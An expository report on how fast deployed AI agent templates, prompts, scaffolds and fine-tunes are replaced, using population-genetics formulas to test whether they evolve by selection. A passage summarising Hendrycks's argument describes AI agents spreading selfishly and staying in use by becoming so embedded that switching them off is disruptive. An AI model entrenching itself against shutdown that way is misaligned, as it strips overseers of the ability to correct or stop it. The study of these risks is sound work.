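# Fast turnover among deployed AI agent instances, scaffolds and fine-tuned variants

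## What agent instances, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tunes are, and why their turnover matters

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It can look up an order, issue a refund or edit a file, and then choose its next step based on the result. Companies start and stop copies of these agents all day, and they keep revising the versions they copy. Turnover is the rate at which new copies or versions replace old ones. Some writers on AI risk think fast turnover will expose AI to evolution by natural selection, because a population with short generations can change a lot in little time. Whether the comparison with living populations holds depends on which part of an agent people replace, how often, and with what.

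### One agent, layer by layer

A hypothetical firm of ten people sells a customer-service agent to online shops. When a shopper writes that a parcel never came, the agent checks the tracking data, asks a question or two, and either orders a replacement or hands the case to a person. Every layer of the firm's product has real counterparts.

The base model is the large trained model on which the rest of the agent is built, and the firm almost certainly rents it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial with real users, and 17 of them used a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Only the supplier can alter a closed model or decide when to retire it. Claude Opus 4.1, which has the date 5 August 2025 in its name, was retired exactly a year later, according to *Model deprecations*,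 Anthropic's public list of retirement dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 of August 2025 on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. Some models last longer (Claude 3 Haiku ran for just over two years), but a small firm can expect to change its base model roughly once a year. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and OpenAI, for its main models, six months. After that, requests to the model fail and the firm's agent stops working. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of the models it retires. The three teams that used open models did not depend on a supplier's timetable, since a firm can run files it holds for as long as it likes.

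The agent may run on a fine-tune, which is a model made by training an existing one further, usually for a narrower purpose. Here the training data might be old support conversations. Fourteen of the 20 teams did no further training, and three of the others did it only for certain large clients who had suitable data. The teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it whenever the base model changes. OpenAI retires the fine-tunes it hosts on the same day as their base models. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training runs from 6 January 2027.

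The system prompt is the standing text the model receives before the customer's first message. For this agent, it would hold the shop's returns policy, the tone to take, and the cases that must go to a human. People still write most system prompts. In the survey that accompanied the interviews, 34% of deployed agents had a hand-written prompt, 45% had one that a person drafted with help from a language model, and 9% had one produced by an automatic optimiser. About half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens (a few hundred words), and a few were longer than 10,000. Anyone at the firm with access can change the prompt in minutes, and a given wording may last anywhere from an afternoon to a year.

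A scaffold, in the wide sense, is all the code, tools, memory and instructions around the model, and the system prompt is its most easily edited part. Usage of the word varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "harness" as two names for the system that lets a model act as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates them. There, scaffolding is what the model works from, meaning its instructions, tool descriptions and rules about memory, and the harness is the program that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and determines when to stop. Of the 20 teams, 17 had built their scaffolds in-house, so the firm's own engineers usually control them. Parts of a scaffold can outlast several base models. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which describes the support agents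 of Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) advise building the data access and the action code first, because these persist when the model changes.

The last item is the instance, one running copy of the agent, which ends when its task or session ends. A reader commenting under Hugging Face's glossary compared this to programming, where a definition file is the blueprint and an instance is a running process created from it. An agent's blueprint, or template, is its stored weights, prompt, tools and code. An instance handling the parcel query might last ten minutes, and only the shopper shapes it, through what she types. The model keeps no memory between calls, although a scaffold can save notes elsewhere for later use.

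Templates that differ in prompt, scaffold or weights are variants of one another. Nubank, for example, built a series of variants of its card-delivery agent. The first, V0, could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions, up to V10, added a step-by-step routine from the manual for human staff, tools for tracking deliveries, a check for frustrated customers, and the ability to reissue a card. The team gave each variant 1% of the traffic at first and more later, and used automated scores to drop the unpromising ones. V6 barely improved customer satisfaction over V0; V8 and V10 improved it most. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 also created a new variant, and the prompt had to change. GPT-4.1 had looked up customer data without being asked, but GPT-5 answered without looking it up until the team added an explicit instruction. Both models are now on OpenAI's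 shutdown list.

### Lewontin's three conditions

That history looks like evolution in a loose sense. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave a stricter one in *The Units of Selection* (1970), where he reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals must differ (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction, or fitness), and parents and offspring must correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). He put heredity more plainly in 1985, saying that offspring must resemble their own parents more than they resemble unrelated members of the population (quoted in Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*).

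Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be genetic or cultural. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

His most striking example involves no cells. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and one resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, if both start in equal numbers, the mutant outnumbers the original about 35 to 1 after twenty minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute. There was variation and heredity but no difference in reproduction, so neither type gained on the other.

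*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) provides a clear example of selection among software agents. Its agents sell answers to arithmetic problems. They all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, which provide the variation. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency, and the simulation removes any agent whose balance falls below zero. It then picks a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and creates a replacement with an altered copy of that parent's prompt. The copying provides heredity, and which agents are copied depends on profit. A comparison run removed two agents at random every round and also chose parents at random, so prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but profit no longer affected which agents survived or were copied.

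One could also imagine removing heredity by writing every new prompt from scratch. Agents would still go bankrupt and newcomers would still replace them at the same rate, but the newcomers would not inherit whatever had made earlier agents profitable.

In Lewontin's scheme, an agent's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, so an excellent agent that nobody copies has a fitness of zero. Fitness is easy to confuse with quality. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which maps evolutionary terms onto AI systems, pairs reproductive fitness with an agent's performance. The two coincide when somebody reliably copies the best performer.

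### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued that AI populations will meet all three of these conditions and that selection will then tend to favour selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

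He expects variation because there will be many AI agents with different jobs. People will adapt assistants to their own needs, and armies and corporations will want their own systems. He expects differential fitness because users adopt agents that are more accurate or cheaper, and developers imitate successful products. Less welcome traits could also help an agent spread. An AI so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive is more likely to remain in use than one that is easy to switch off.

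Hendrycks calls the remaining condition "retention" and defines it loosely. In his account, it holds as long as developers make each generation of AIs by copying earlier ones, or the new AIs learn from earlier ones or are influenced by them in any way. Retention doesn't require reproduction. Chemistry descends from alchemy, for example, though ideas have no chromosomes. In another of his examples, Internet Explorer declined, Chrome spread, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome. Even a model that a company trains from scratch meets the condition, because the company reuses architectures and datasets that worked before. His formal argument uses the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in a population, which on his reading requires only similarity between successive versions.

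Dropping literal reproduction seems right, and Lewontin's openness about mechanism allows it. But similarity alone is a weaker requirement than Lewontin's, because selection needs the differences between variants to carry over to their successors. Two firms that have never seen each other's work may sell agents that behave much alike because both run on Claude. Each firm's new version will then resemble the rival's version nearly as much as it resembles its own predecessor. Hendrycks's own appendix comes closer to Lewontin's requirement. Following Godfrey-Smith, it requires that a trait vary, that the trait help cause some individuals to leave more information behind than others, and that the variation can persist into the next generation. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, add that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, which a population can meet strongly or barely, and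 object that human breeders can select for docility, as with farm animals.

Fast turnover matters because selection acts once per generation. If one variant leaves 1% more copies than another in each generation, the ratio between them shifts a thousandfold in about 700 generations. That takes some 17,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years with one generation a day. In a scenario he labels fictional and speculative, Hendrycks writes that several AI generations could fit into minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Boudry and Friederich reject his conclusion, but in restating his case they grant that fast turnover would let selection build complex adaptations in AI almost at once. Fast turnover also limits safety tests, which cover only the variants that exist on the day of the test. Hendrycks expects that AIs able to adapt on their own could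 go through thousands of unsupervised changes an hour after release.

### Turnover without generations

All of this counts generations. A generation is one step from a template to a new template that a person or program has copied or derived from it, so how often agents start and stop doesn't show how many generations have passed. If a call centre restarts the same program a million times in a month, its turnover is enormous, but there has been no new generation because every instance comes from the same unchanged template.

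Instances behave differently because model outputs vary from run to run. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If nothing from a successful run is added to the template, the next run has the same 75% chance of success.

Variants of Nubank's agent handled a large number of customer conversations, each with its own instance, but the path from V0 to V10 contains at most ten generations. A template's popularity is also a poor guide to how many new versions will be made from it, since a hundred developers can adapt a template that hardly anyone runs, while nobody may adapt one that has started a billion instances.

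For deployed AI, then, the evolutionary argument depends on two factual questions. The first is how many different variants exist at a time and how quickly new ones descend from old ones, not counting restarts of the same template. The second is whether a new variant inherits traits specific to its parent, so that it resembles that parent more than it resembles other agents built on the same few base models.

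## How population size, generation time and heredity set the speed of selection

Evolutionary biologists use equations to calculate the rate of change from the number of variants, the length of a generation and the strength of inheritance. They developed these equations for animals and plants, but the equations require only parents, offspring and measurable traits, so they also apply to agent templates.

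### Selection and inheritance in one equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who moved into evolutionary theory, published the most general of these equations in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The trait z can be anything measurable about a parent, such as the percentage of parcel queries a customer-service agent settles without human help. A parent's fitness w is the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks a population average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is positive when parents with high values of z tend to leave more copies. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its own offspring. E averages w Δz over all parents, so a parent with many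 copies counts for more. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the selection part of the change and the last term the transmission part.

Suppose a firm has four templates that settle 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of queries, or 65% on average. It drops the first two and derives two new templates from each of the others, so w is 0, 0, 2 and 2, with an average of 1. The covariance is 10 percentage points. If the new templates perform as well as their parents did, the transmission term is zero and the average rises to 75%. If each new template scores halfway between its parent's score and 65%, the transmission term is −5 and the average rises only to 70%. If the new templates' scores are unrelated to their parents' and again average 65%, the term is −10, which cancels the covariance and leaves the average where it started.

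Animal breeders use a shorter formula, R = h²S. The selection differential S is the average of the chosen parents, weighted by the copies they leave, minus the average of the whole population (10 points in the example). The response R is the change in the offspring's average. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes the heritability h² (a single symbol, despite the exponent) as the fraction of the change within a generation that reaches the next one. In the three cases above it is 1, ½ and 0.

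Frank derives the breeder's equation from Price's equation by splitting each parent's trait z into a part g that the parent passes on and a remainder ε that it does not. The transmission term cancels the change due to selection on ε. This leaves the covariance of w with g, which equals S multiplied by h², where h² is Var(g)/Var(z), the variance of the inherited part divided by the variance of the whole trait.

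When heritability (h²) is zero, the response to selection is zero however large the selection differential (S). Population size and generation time do not appear in the formula. A larger population can allow stricter selection, and shorter generations allow more rounds of it, but neither produces a response if h² is zero. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) works through the limiting case in which individuals differ only by chance, as instances of a single template do. The selected parents are closer to the favoured value than the population as a whole, but their offspring have the same average as the original population.

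*The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of red deer, found that females that gave birth earlier in the year left more offspring over their lifetimes, with a selection differential of −1.37 days. With a heritability of 0.17, the breeder's equation predicts that births will come about a quarter of a day earlier each generation. A deer generation lasts around eight years, so the predicted shift over the 45 years of the study is 1.45 days. With daily generations, the same selection and heritability would produce that shift in about six days.

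Skills that all templates draw from a shared base model raise z̄ but add nothing to Var(g), because heritability concerns differences between parents. A better base model can also improve every agent at once without any selection. Price's equation includes that improvement in its transmission term, but the breeder's equation omits it. The breeder's equation also assumes that the inherited part and the noise both follow bell curves. In Houchmandzadeh's example of a population mixed from two groups, R/S differs from h² and changes with how strictly the breeder selects. A collection of templates built on two different base models could well be such a mixture.

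Price's equation is true of any population because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Critics have compared it to a footballer's advice to score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself and defends it as a definition of selection. Frank adds that the equation holds even if descendants are assigned to ancestors arbitrarily, with no likeness between them. Because it holds with or without heredity, Hendrycks's use of it cannot show that AI populations will respond to selection. Showing that would require measuring the equation's two terms in those populations.

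Some new templates have no parent because a developer wrote them from scratch. Frank gives a simplified form of Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's extension, which covers this case. If half of the firm's new templates had no parent and settled 65% of queries on average, the best possible response to selection would drop from 10 points to 5.

When AIs design their own successors, a successor may have little in common with its designer. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this process with people deciding how much computing power each AI's successors receive, so computing power is the measure of fitness. With exact copying, average fitness can only rise, at a rate equal to the variance in fitness divided by its average. Without exact copying, fitness can fall. In the simplest example, each AI designs a single successor worse than itself, and fitness falls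 towards zero even though people control the resources. Harris proves that fitness will rise to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

### What a larger population adds

A larger population produces more new variants per generation. Suppose, for illustration, that one edit in 10,000 is an improvement. If each template leaves one edited descendant per generation, fifty templates will produce an improvement about once in 200 generations, while a million will produce about a hundred every generation.

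Chance eliminates most new variants. Each begins as a single copy and may leave no descendants for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as its author changing jobs and nobody opening the file again. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage of one variant over another in copies left per generation. When s is small, about 37% of new variants disappear in the first generation, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*. A variant's chance of eventually taking over the population is roughly 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring per parent. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* covers this approximation. A variant with s = 0.05 has about a 10% chance if ρ² is 1, but only a 1% chance if a few parents leave most of the offspring and ρ² is 10.

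Under Haldane's formula, a single new copy's chance of lasting does not depend on population size. But a large population produces the same useful variant more often, which makes it more likely that at least one line will last. If an improvement arises ten separate times and each line has a 10% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one lasts is about 65%.

Luck also matters less in larger populations. By Motoo Kimura's standard formula, a variant with s = 0.05 that starts as one copy in a population of ten has a 15% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a variant with no advantage. Being better makes little difference at that size. In a population of 1,000, the chances are 9.5% and 0.1%, so the better variant is nearly 100 times as likely to take over.

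A headcount can badly overstate the population size that matters for selection. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, N_e, which *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* defines as the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random drift as the real one. In the idealised population, each newcomer's parent is drawn at random, so all parents have equal prospects, whereas the prospects of real parents often differ enormously. *The Ne /N ratio in applied conservation* compares hypothetical sets of ten parents, each set leaving 75 offspring in total. When each parent leaves between five and ten offspring, N_e is about 10. When three parents leave 25 each and the others none, it is 3.1. When eight parents reproduce but one leaves 50 offspring and another 19, it is only 2.

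N_e is easy to approximate for templates. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* treats it as a diversity index of the kind ecologists use. They square each type's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. A firm with 50 templates that derives nine in ten of its new ones from a single favourite has an N_e of about 1.2. The favourite's incidental habits spread along with its strengths, so if the template that is best at tracing parcels also apologises too much, most of the next generation will too.

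A population with a small N_e also loses variation faster. Under drift alone, the probability that two randomly drawn members differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N_e per generation. With an N_e of 50, this probability halves in about 34 generations, and with an N_e of a million it would take nearly 700,000. New edits add variation, and how much of the loss they offset depends on how many people are editing.

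Population size depends on what counts as an individual. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) applies the same drift formula to a model trained on its parent's output. The individuals are the training examples that pass from parent to child, so a lineage with one model per generation can still have a population of hundreds.

With prompts and scaffolds, the unit that people copy is the template. If a million instances run from 50 templates, selection has only 50 variants to act on, and effectively fewer if a handful of templates supply most of the copies. More instances do make selection among those templates more accurate, because each template's success rate is measured over more runs. Suppose the templates' true success rates cluster around 75%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. After 20 runs per template, the typical error in a measured success rate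 is almost 10 points, and even with perfect copying the measured score would have a heritability of only about 0.09. After 20,000 runs per template, the error falls to 0.3 points and the heritability rises to about 0.99.

### How long a better variant takes to spread

A variant's odds are its share of the population divided by everyone else's share. If it leaves 1 + s copies for each copy its rivals leave, its odds grow by a factor of 1 + s per generation. For a variant that starts at one in a million to reach half the population, its odds must grow about a millionfold. This takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1 + s) generations, or about 283 for s = 0.05 and 34 for s = 0.5.

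To convert generations into dates, suppose people derive new templates once a day and replace the base model after 120 days. Like s and the starting share, these figures are illustrative assumptions. The table also shows the result for weekly generations, of which 17 fit into the 120 days.

| Advantage s | Generations from one in a million to half | Share after 120 daily generations | Share after 17 weekly generations |
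|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,388 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| 0.05 | 283 | 0.035% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 145 | 8.5% | 0.0005% |
| 0.2 | 76 | 99.97% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 34 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

The variant with a 5% advantage is still very rare when the base model changes, and if its advantage depended on the old model, it has to start again. To reach half the population before the change, it would need an s of about 0.12. With weekly generations, it would need an s of about 1.25, which means leaving more than twice as many copies as its rivals every week.

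These results are sensitive to the inputs. If the base model stays for a full year, which is closer to the time between release and retirement for many commercial models, the variant with s = 0.05 passes 50% in the tenth month and ends the year at 98%. But a generation a day may be faster than is realistic. Nubank's card-delivery agent went from V0 to V10 in at most ten steps, which would multiply the odds of a variant with s = 0.05 by only 1.6.

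The time a new variant takes to spread depends on the logarithm of its starting share, so even a much smaller starting share lengthens it only moderately. In a population of 50 templates, a single new one with s = 0.05 needs 80 generations to make up half the population. In a population 20,000 times larger, it needs 283. A large population therefore yields more improvements, but each takes longer to spread.

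The formula assumes that the variant has already avoided being lost by chance while rare. About nine in ten variants with s = 0.05 are lost this way, whereas more than half of those with s = 0.5 survive. The formula also assumes perfect copying. If one copy in twenty loses the variant's advantage, the odds of a rare variant with s = 0.05 change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, per generation. The variant then slowly declines, and faster turnover speeds up the decline.

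### When variants also learn or search

A variant in these calculations can spread or vanish but not improve, whereas people and programs do improve prompts and agents between versions. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao compare three ways a population might catch up after its environment changes, which they call Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution.

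Their individuals choose between two actions, a and b. In every generation the environment rewards one of the actions, and it is the same one for everybody. Those who chose it leave m offspring each and the others leave none. Action a pays off with probability p. What an individual inherits is a number f, the probability that it chooses a. A lineage whose members always chose a would die out the first time b paid off, so the fastest long-run growth comes from dividing the lineage between the actions in proportion to their chances, with f = p. Any other f loses growth, and the loss per generation is

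p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this quantity growth regret. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when f = p.

The environment then changes once, permanently, giving p a new value. A small fraction of the population already has the behaviour that suits the new value, and the rest have the old behaviour. Adaptation time is the number of generations until the population's regret falls to a chosen fraction of its initial value. In the main numerical example, p moves from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour, and the target is 1% of the initial regret.

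Under Darwinian evolution nobody's behaviour changes, so the better-adapted lineage has to outgrow the other, which takes about 145 generations on average. Much as with the spreading variant above, the logarithm of the better lineage's odds rises by an average of 0.081 per generation, as if s were about 0.084. Each tenfold cut in the initial share adds roughly 28 generations, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If nobody has the right behaviour at the start, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

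Lamarckian evolution adds inherited learning. In each generation, the poorly adapted lineage closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring start from there. With λ = 0.1, the population needs 22 generations. The expected time now has an upper limit that holds for any initial share, including zero, because the poorly adapted lineage can learn the right behaviour without being replaced by another lineage.

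In the agent-directed version, the lineage also produces n modified versions of itself each generation. Each modified version closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as before. With ρ = 0.5, producing one modified version per generation cuts the time to 6.2 generations, producing five cuts it to 4.1, and producing twenty cuts it to about 3.7. The returns diminish because no single modified version can close more than half of the gap. If ρ were 1, the gain would keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of n.

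The full ranking, with search fastest and selection among fixed behaviours slowest, holds only if learning is effective enough. In the example, λ has to exceed 0.078. With λ = 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone takes. Learning this weak slows selection because it makes the two lineages more alike, which reduces the growth advantage that selection relies on.

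Much of the speed comes from the assumptions. In the model, every bout of learning and every attempted modification moves towards the right answer, and the evaluator always identifies the attempt that came closest. Real edits can make an agent worse. Time is also measured in generations rather than hours, so a search that takes a week appears as fast as one that takes a minute. The theorems show how much a lineage gains from reliable improvement, but not how reliable improvement is in practice.

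Still, the model probably fits ordinary work on prompts better than the table above does. When Nubank's engineers moved to GPT-5, they added the missing instruction themselves instead of waiting for a rare better prompt to take over. Such an edit makes the transmission term in Price's equation positive. The average then improves even if every template leaves the same number of copies, so fast improvement in deployed agents is weak evidence of fast selection.

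Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that has the wrong target. Learning and search then move the lineage towards a value p̃ that differs from the true p. The lineage approaches p̃ as fast as it would approach p with a correct evaluator. More attempts per generation get it there sooner but do not correct the error, so regret measured against the true p levels off above zero.

In the model, the population as a whole can recover because a second lineage has kept the right behaviour and reproduction depends on real outcomes rather than the evaluator's score. Recovery is slowest when the error is small, because the correct lineage then gains little each generation. If the true value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, that lineage needs roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Deployed templates may not recover even this slowly. If a firm uses the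 same flawed score to improve its templates and to decide which of them to copy, selection does not favour a template with the right behaviour.

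## What a running instance leaves behind when it ends

Two of the three processes that Lo and Zhao compare rely on offspring starting from what their parents learned. Most running agents pass on nothing they learn, because of how instances start and end.

### From first message to closed chat

When a shopper opens a chat about her missing parcel, the server has usually held the model's weights in memory for hours or days. The new instance shares that copy of the weights with many other simultaneous conversations, but it has its own context, the text that the model reads before producing each piece of output. The scaffold starts the context with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the shopper's message. The model then produces a reply or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the case closes.

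An instance can learn while it runs. Suppose that after two failed searches it works out that one courier marks parcels as delivered the evening before they arrive. That finding is now in the context, so it can shape every later reply in the conversation. The weights don't change, because producing text only reads them and changing them would take a separate training run. When the chat closes, the scaffold discards the context. The next shopper with the same problem gets an instance with the same weights and the same opening text, which has to work out the courier's habit again.

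### Body cells and branches

A template is roughly like the cells in an animal that give rise to eggs and sperm, and its instances are like the other cells of the body. The cells lining a person's gut are replaced every few days, but this doesn't add a human generation, because only eggs and sperm produce a new person. The German biologist August Weismann distinguished these two kinds of cells in the late nineteenth century and argued that changes to the rest of the body during life do not reach the eggs and sperm.

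Body cells still affect how many offspring an animal has, because a healthy animal is more likely to reproduce. Similarly, if the parcel conversations go well, the firm is more likely to keep the template and derive new templates from it. The instances' performance therefore affects how often people copy the template, but the copies don't include what the instances learned.

The comparison with body cells fails in two respects. Body cells descend from other body cells, so a mutation that makes a cell divide faster can spread within one body, as happens in cancer. Ordinary instances do not evolve even that much, because each starts from the template rather than another instance. The barrier is also much easier to cross in agents. In animals it is part of how the body develops, but a programmer can remove it from an agent with a few lines of code that save a file for later instances to read.

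An agent with such a file is more like a plant. Plants don't set their reproductive cells aside early in life, so a mutation in a growing shoot can reach the flowers and seeds of that branch. Growers can also copy the branch itself by grafting. Ruby Red grapefruit comes from a limb with unusually red fruit that a Texas grower noticed in 1929, and growers have grafted it ever since.

### How many instances run, and for how long

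Published figures on agent use measure different things, and none is a total number of instances. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These sessions are only a sample, since they come to fewer than two per person over about half a year, while the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool.

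A session usually contains many turns. A turn is the agent's uninterrupted work between one human message and the next. The Decoder, a news site, reported from Anthropic's data that the median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns took more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. These figures are only a lower limit on how long an instance lasts, because a programmer can keep one session going for dozens of turns.

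OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of roughly 10,000 agents, running at the same time, that solved a famous mathematical problem about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI does not say how long individual agents ran, and the total number of instances depends heavily on this. If the group had stayed at full size for all 88 hours, there would have been 10,000 instances if every agent had lasted throughout, or 880,000 if each had been replaced after an hour.

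Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series on AI trends, put growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, as of November 2026. Total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The number of agents may have grown by more or less than 4.6 times, depending on how much work each one does.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's agents solved a problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

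OpenAI started the effort on 1 September 2026. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and assigned some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents working on an easier problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity, solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the new solution in their prompts. Later it used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote follow-up prompts from them. The group that found the proof on 5 September had received one of these prompts.

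*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* opens with this run and compares it to evolution, because the system generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed information to later attempts. The comparison fits the mathematical ideas better than the agents. Ideas varied between groups, and the useful ones spread into more prompts, but OpenAI describes no step in which it made extra copies of agents that had done well.

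The later agents therefore inherited mainly findings. Their dispositions, such as how long they persist with a failing approach or how openly they admit a gap in a proof, came largely from the weights. The weights also changed during the effort, when OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. But that version came from a training run that had begun on 28 August, before the agents started, and any new disposition would have reached successful and unsuccessful agents alike.

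Text can still alter how an agent behaves. An agent prompted for a counterexample produces different work from one prompted for a proof, and a group that exchanges messages for days may develop its own way of working. A new agent that reads those messages would then resemble its own group more than the others, which is a weak form of heredity between groups. OpenAI probably reduced the differences between groups when it shared each group's best insights with the others.

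The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the problem and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, an average of 13 million tokens for each of the group's 10,000 places. That is enough to fill a million-token context thirteen times, so an agent with a context of that size that lasted for most of the run would have had to drop or condense most of its own work several times.

### Notes, memories, skills and transcripts

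As Lo and Zhao recount, Farmer and Belin predicted in 1991 that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than living ones, partly because they would pass on acquired characteristics directly. Today's agents pass on what they learn in several ways, which differ in who receives the information and how much of it survives.

A handover note is the closest thing to inheritance from a single parent. When a context fills up or a session ends, the agent writes down where the task stands and what to do next, and the scaffold gives the note to the instance that takes over. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold of the same name with a related feature that carries an agent's goal from one continuation to the next until the agent achieves it.

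A note goes to one successor, and much of its content may be lost over repeated handovers. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving a given detail, more than half of the details are gone after seven handovers. Losses this large would also make selection between lines of agents difficult, because a habit that a tenth of successors fail to pick up can spread only if agents with the habit leave over 11% more successors than agents without it.

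Memory files last longer, and more instances usually read them. *Prime Agent* distinguishes local entries, which belong to one session, from global ones, which an agent must explicitly request and later sessions can also use. The customer-service agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) share one memory, which they search before completing a task. They can also save a short lesson "so future agents handle similar requests better", leaving out one-off facts such as names and account numbers. In such a system, the discovery about the courier would be available to every later instance, regardless of how that instance was related to the one that made the discovery.

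Sharing what agents learn can reduce the differences between them, which leaves less for selection to act on. Suppose three agents each settle 70% of queries, and a fourth has learned a trick and settles 74%, so the average is 71%. If the fourth writes the trick to a shared memory and the others use it, all four settle 74%. The average has risen by 3 points without selection, and the agents no longer differ. Suppose instead that each agent keeps private notes, and the firm replaces all four with new agents that start from the best one's notes. The average again rises from 71% to 74%, but entirely through selection. In Price's equation, the first rise belongs to the transmission term and the second to the covariance of fitness and trait.

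A perfectly copied memory file may still contain a wrong lesson. For example, an agent might blame a courier for a quirk that appeared only once. *Learning on the Job* lets agents correct a memory that was close but incomplete, and has them report which of the retrieved lessons were relevant. The method in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) revises stored experience according to how well it works in later tasks. Such corrections improve the memory, but the version a later agent reads may differ a good deal from what the first one wrote.

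A shared log keeps everything, including mistakes. Any member of one of OpenAI's groups could in principle learn from any other member's messages, but no agent could fit 2.7 million messages in its context. What gets passed on therefore depends on who searches or summarises the log. In the Navier–Stokes run, Codex did part of this work and people turned the results into prompts, so an agent's findings could reach groups it had never exchanged messages with.

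### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Agents can also edit the prompt and tools they run on. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a scaffold in which an agent does this in the middle of a task, without restarting. The agent can change its system prompt, which holds the current strategy and ideas to test; its memory, which holds facts and possible rules; its skills, which are small reusable Python programs; and its subagents, which are helpers for particular jobs. From time to time, and whenever the agent loses a game or completes a level, a separate model call rereads the raw record of play and rewrites all four, while the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

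Karten and his colleagues tested Continual Harness on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with hidden rules. They ran each game once and gave the agent no prior information. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.5% and cost $774. Hermes, another scaffold with memory and skills, scored 8.3% with the same model and cost $5,674. Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64, but on those levels it needed about 15 times as many actions as a human, while Continual Harness needed only about 1.5 times as many.

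Much of the difference seems to come from what each agent saved. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes used 86% of its tool calls to run code and only 0.07% to save skills or memories, so it kept rewriting programs it had already written. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from saving alone.

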